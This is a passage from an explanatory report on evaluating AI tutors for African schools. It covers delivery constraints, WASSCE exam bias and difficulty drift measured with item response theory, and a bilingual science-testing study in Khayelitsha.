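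Much larger projects are under way. In 2025 Ghana's education ministry and its partners launched AI apps for individual senior high school subjects, intended to support more than 68,000 teachers and 1.4 million pupils. Nyaaba and colleagues object that the apps depend on a foreign commercial platform. At that scale, even a rare error would reach many classrooms. Testing the apps on past WASSCE papers would be a simple precaution.

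### Delivery as the bottleneck

Some people working in African education think debates about content miss the main problem. *'The Curriculum Has Never Been Our Bottleneck. Delivery Is'* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that Kume Luvhani, co-founder of the organisation Vaxowave, argued at a roundtable at the University of the Witwatersrand in Johannesburg that delivery, rather than the curriculum, has always been the bottleneck.

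The trials give this view some support. De Simone and colleagues could use only schools with computer labs, and even there, power cuts and lost connections interrupted their sessions. In Sierra Leone, nine teachers complained about the internet or electricity, even though the project had stationed a monitor at each school to charge devices and fix faults. Rori's makers chose WhatsApp because most West Africans own a mobile phone, while fewer than 20% have a home computer and a good connection.

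Local knowledge is not enough without good delivery. During the school closures of 2020, researchers in Sierra Leone arranged for teachers to tutor primary pupils by phone. *Live tutoring calls did not improve learning* (2023) reports a randomised trial with 4,399 pupils in which the calls had no effect on maths or language scores. The teachers were working in their own country, so unfamiliarity with the curriculum is unlikely to explain the result. The calls were meant to supplement radio lessons, but a third of the children who received calls did not listen to educational radio at all.

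Pant and colleagues at Wadhwani AI propose testing content and delivery together by evaluating the whole system that people use, including the device, the connection and what happens when something fails. They separate three kinds of result: how well each component works, whether the user completes the task, and how far performance falls under difficult conditions. For a chatbot, those conditions include slow connections, requests that time out and questions in several languages. Buyers would then get a one-page card showing which devices and networks the testers used, the worst result for any group or site, and whether the system was ready for wide use.

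How often a pupil receives a correct answer depends on both the AI tutor's accuracy and the school's internet connection. Suppose a tutor answers 95% of syllabus questions correctly, but only 80% of its replies reach the pupil. She then receives a correct answer 0.95 × 0.80 = 76% of the time. Perfect accuracy would raise this to 80%, while a perfect connection would raise it to 95%, so a better router would help this school far more than a better model.

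Replies that never arrive may well be a larger problem than wrong answers in many schools today, but wrong answers still matter because they are harder to notice. A pupil who gets no reply can ask her teacher, but she may not realise that a reply is wrong and could repeat it in an exam. As connections improve, wrong answers will make up a growing share of the failures.

The proposal draws on experience in public health in India, where screening models for lung disease kept their laboratory scores but became less reliable with background noise and poor microphones. Nobody knows yet whether tutoring models in schools lose as much reliability. The proposed card also has no entry for price, which a school would need to know. Pant and colleagues discuss cost mainly in terms of whether people can afford a device, but a school also has to pay for data and, in many cases, to use the model.

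### Bias and drift in the WASSCE

A benchmark made from WASSCE papers could supply the missing syllabus content, but the exam has faults of its own. Baidoo-Anu and Raji examined maths, science and English questions set in Ghana and Nigeria from 2019 to 2021. Many of the names and situations were Western, and some questions mentioned objects or experiences that African pupils might not know. Maths and science questions sometimes used complicated technical language without a diagram that could have helped.

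A WASSCE benchmark would therefore be West African in its source curriculum, but partly Western in the people and places it mentions.

Baidoo-Anu and Raji analysed the wording of questions, not pupils' answers, so their study does not show how many marks pupils lose because of unfamiliar references. A Western setting may make a question harder for a pupil in northern Ghana but slightly easier for a language model trained largely on Western text. If so, the model's score would overstate how well it handles the situations that local pupils describe.

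The difficulty of the exam also changes from year to year. Ghana's pass rate in core maths was 82% in 2012, 54% in 2015 and 86% in 2019. Commentators have blamed cheating or education policy for such swings. Rossiter and colleagues tested the simpler explanation that some years' exams were harder than others by giving questions from all nine exams between 2011 and 2019 to the same 4,380 pupils. They mixed the years within each test booklet, so differences in ability between one year's candidates and the next could not affect the comparison.

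For multiple-choice questions, they modelled the chance of a correct answer as

*P* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*))),

where *θ* is the pupil's ability, *b* is the question's difficulty and *a* is how sharply the question separates strong pupils from weak ones. Take a pupil with *θ* = 0 and a question with *a* = 1. If *b* is 0, she has a 50% chance of getting it right. If the examiners set an easier question, with *b* = −1, her chance rises to 73%, although she knows no more than before.

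Rossiter and colleagues estimated that, with pupils' ability held constant, differences in exam difficulty would make the pass rate range from 48% to 85%. Difficulty explained more than 80% of the variation in passes. About half of the candidates who failed maths in 2015 would have passed the 2019 exam.

These swings matter less when ranking models, as long as every model is tested on the same paper. They would be a serious problem if a developer tested one model on the 2015 paper and its successor on the 2019 paper, then reported the difference as progress. They also make it harder to use new papers to detect contamination, since a model might score lower on this year's exam only because the exam was harder. A claim that a model "would pass the WASSCE" also means little unless it specifies the year of the exam.

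The same study offers a way round the problem, because Rossiter and colleagues reproduced 567 maths questions word for word and estimated how hard each one was for Ghanaian pupils. The West African Examinations Council helped them to obtain digital copies of the papers. If the council allowed it, researchers could give those questions to language models and place the results on the same scale as the pupils' scores. They would have to check that the scale made sense for models, which may find a wordy question easy and a diagram hard. But much of the work on a WASSCE maths benchmark was complete by 2021.

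### Science tests in two languages

Even a fair and stable exam may understate what pupils know if it is only in English. In allAfrica's *What Happened When a South African School Switched From English to Bilingual* (2026), the education researcher Robyn Tyler describes a study of 168 fourth-grade pupils at a school in Khayelitsha, a township outside Cape Town. One teacher taught science to four classes in English and isiXhosa, the pupils' home language, using a bilingual textbook. The pass rate was 86% in the class that then took a test with every question in both languages, and 51% in the classes that took it in English only.

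If the classes were the same size, about 36 of 42 pupils passed the bilingual test and 64 of 126 passed the English one. The gap is too large to be explained by chance in individual pupils' answers, but the bilingual group was a single class and may already have been stronger. Tyler does not say how the researchers chose that class. Giving each pupil half the questions in English and half in both languages would have removed this doubt.

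The result matters for AI tutors because they also judge what pupils know. When a pupil gives a wrong answer in English, a tutor might explain the science again even though the pupil had only misunderstood a word. About 80% of pupils in South Africa's public schools learn in a language other than their home language, so this mistake could be common. AfriMGSM and similar benchmarks would not reveal it, because they present each problem in one language at a time and test whether the model can solve it, not whether the model can identify why a pupil got it wrong.

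Some tools can already switch languages. A teacher in Sierra Leone saw Gemini offer to explain the laws of indices in Krio, the country's most widely spoken language. Teachers there also said that many pupils struggled to read English, yet pupils with low reading scores gained about as much from Gemini as the others. Working in pairs may have helped, because one pupil could read for both. A bilingual benchmark could use the Khayelitsha design by including pupils' answers in isiXhosa, English and a mixture of the two, and testing whether a model gives the same science the same mark in each.
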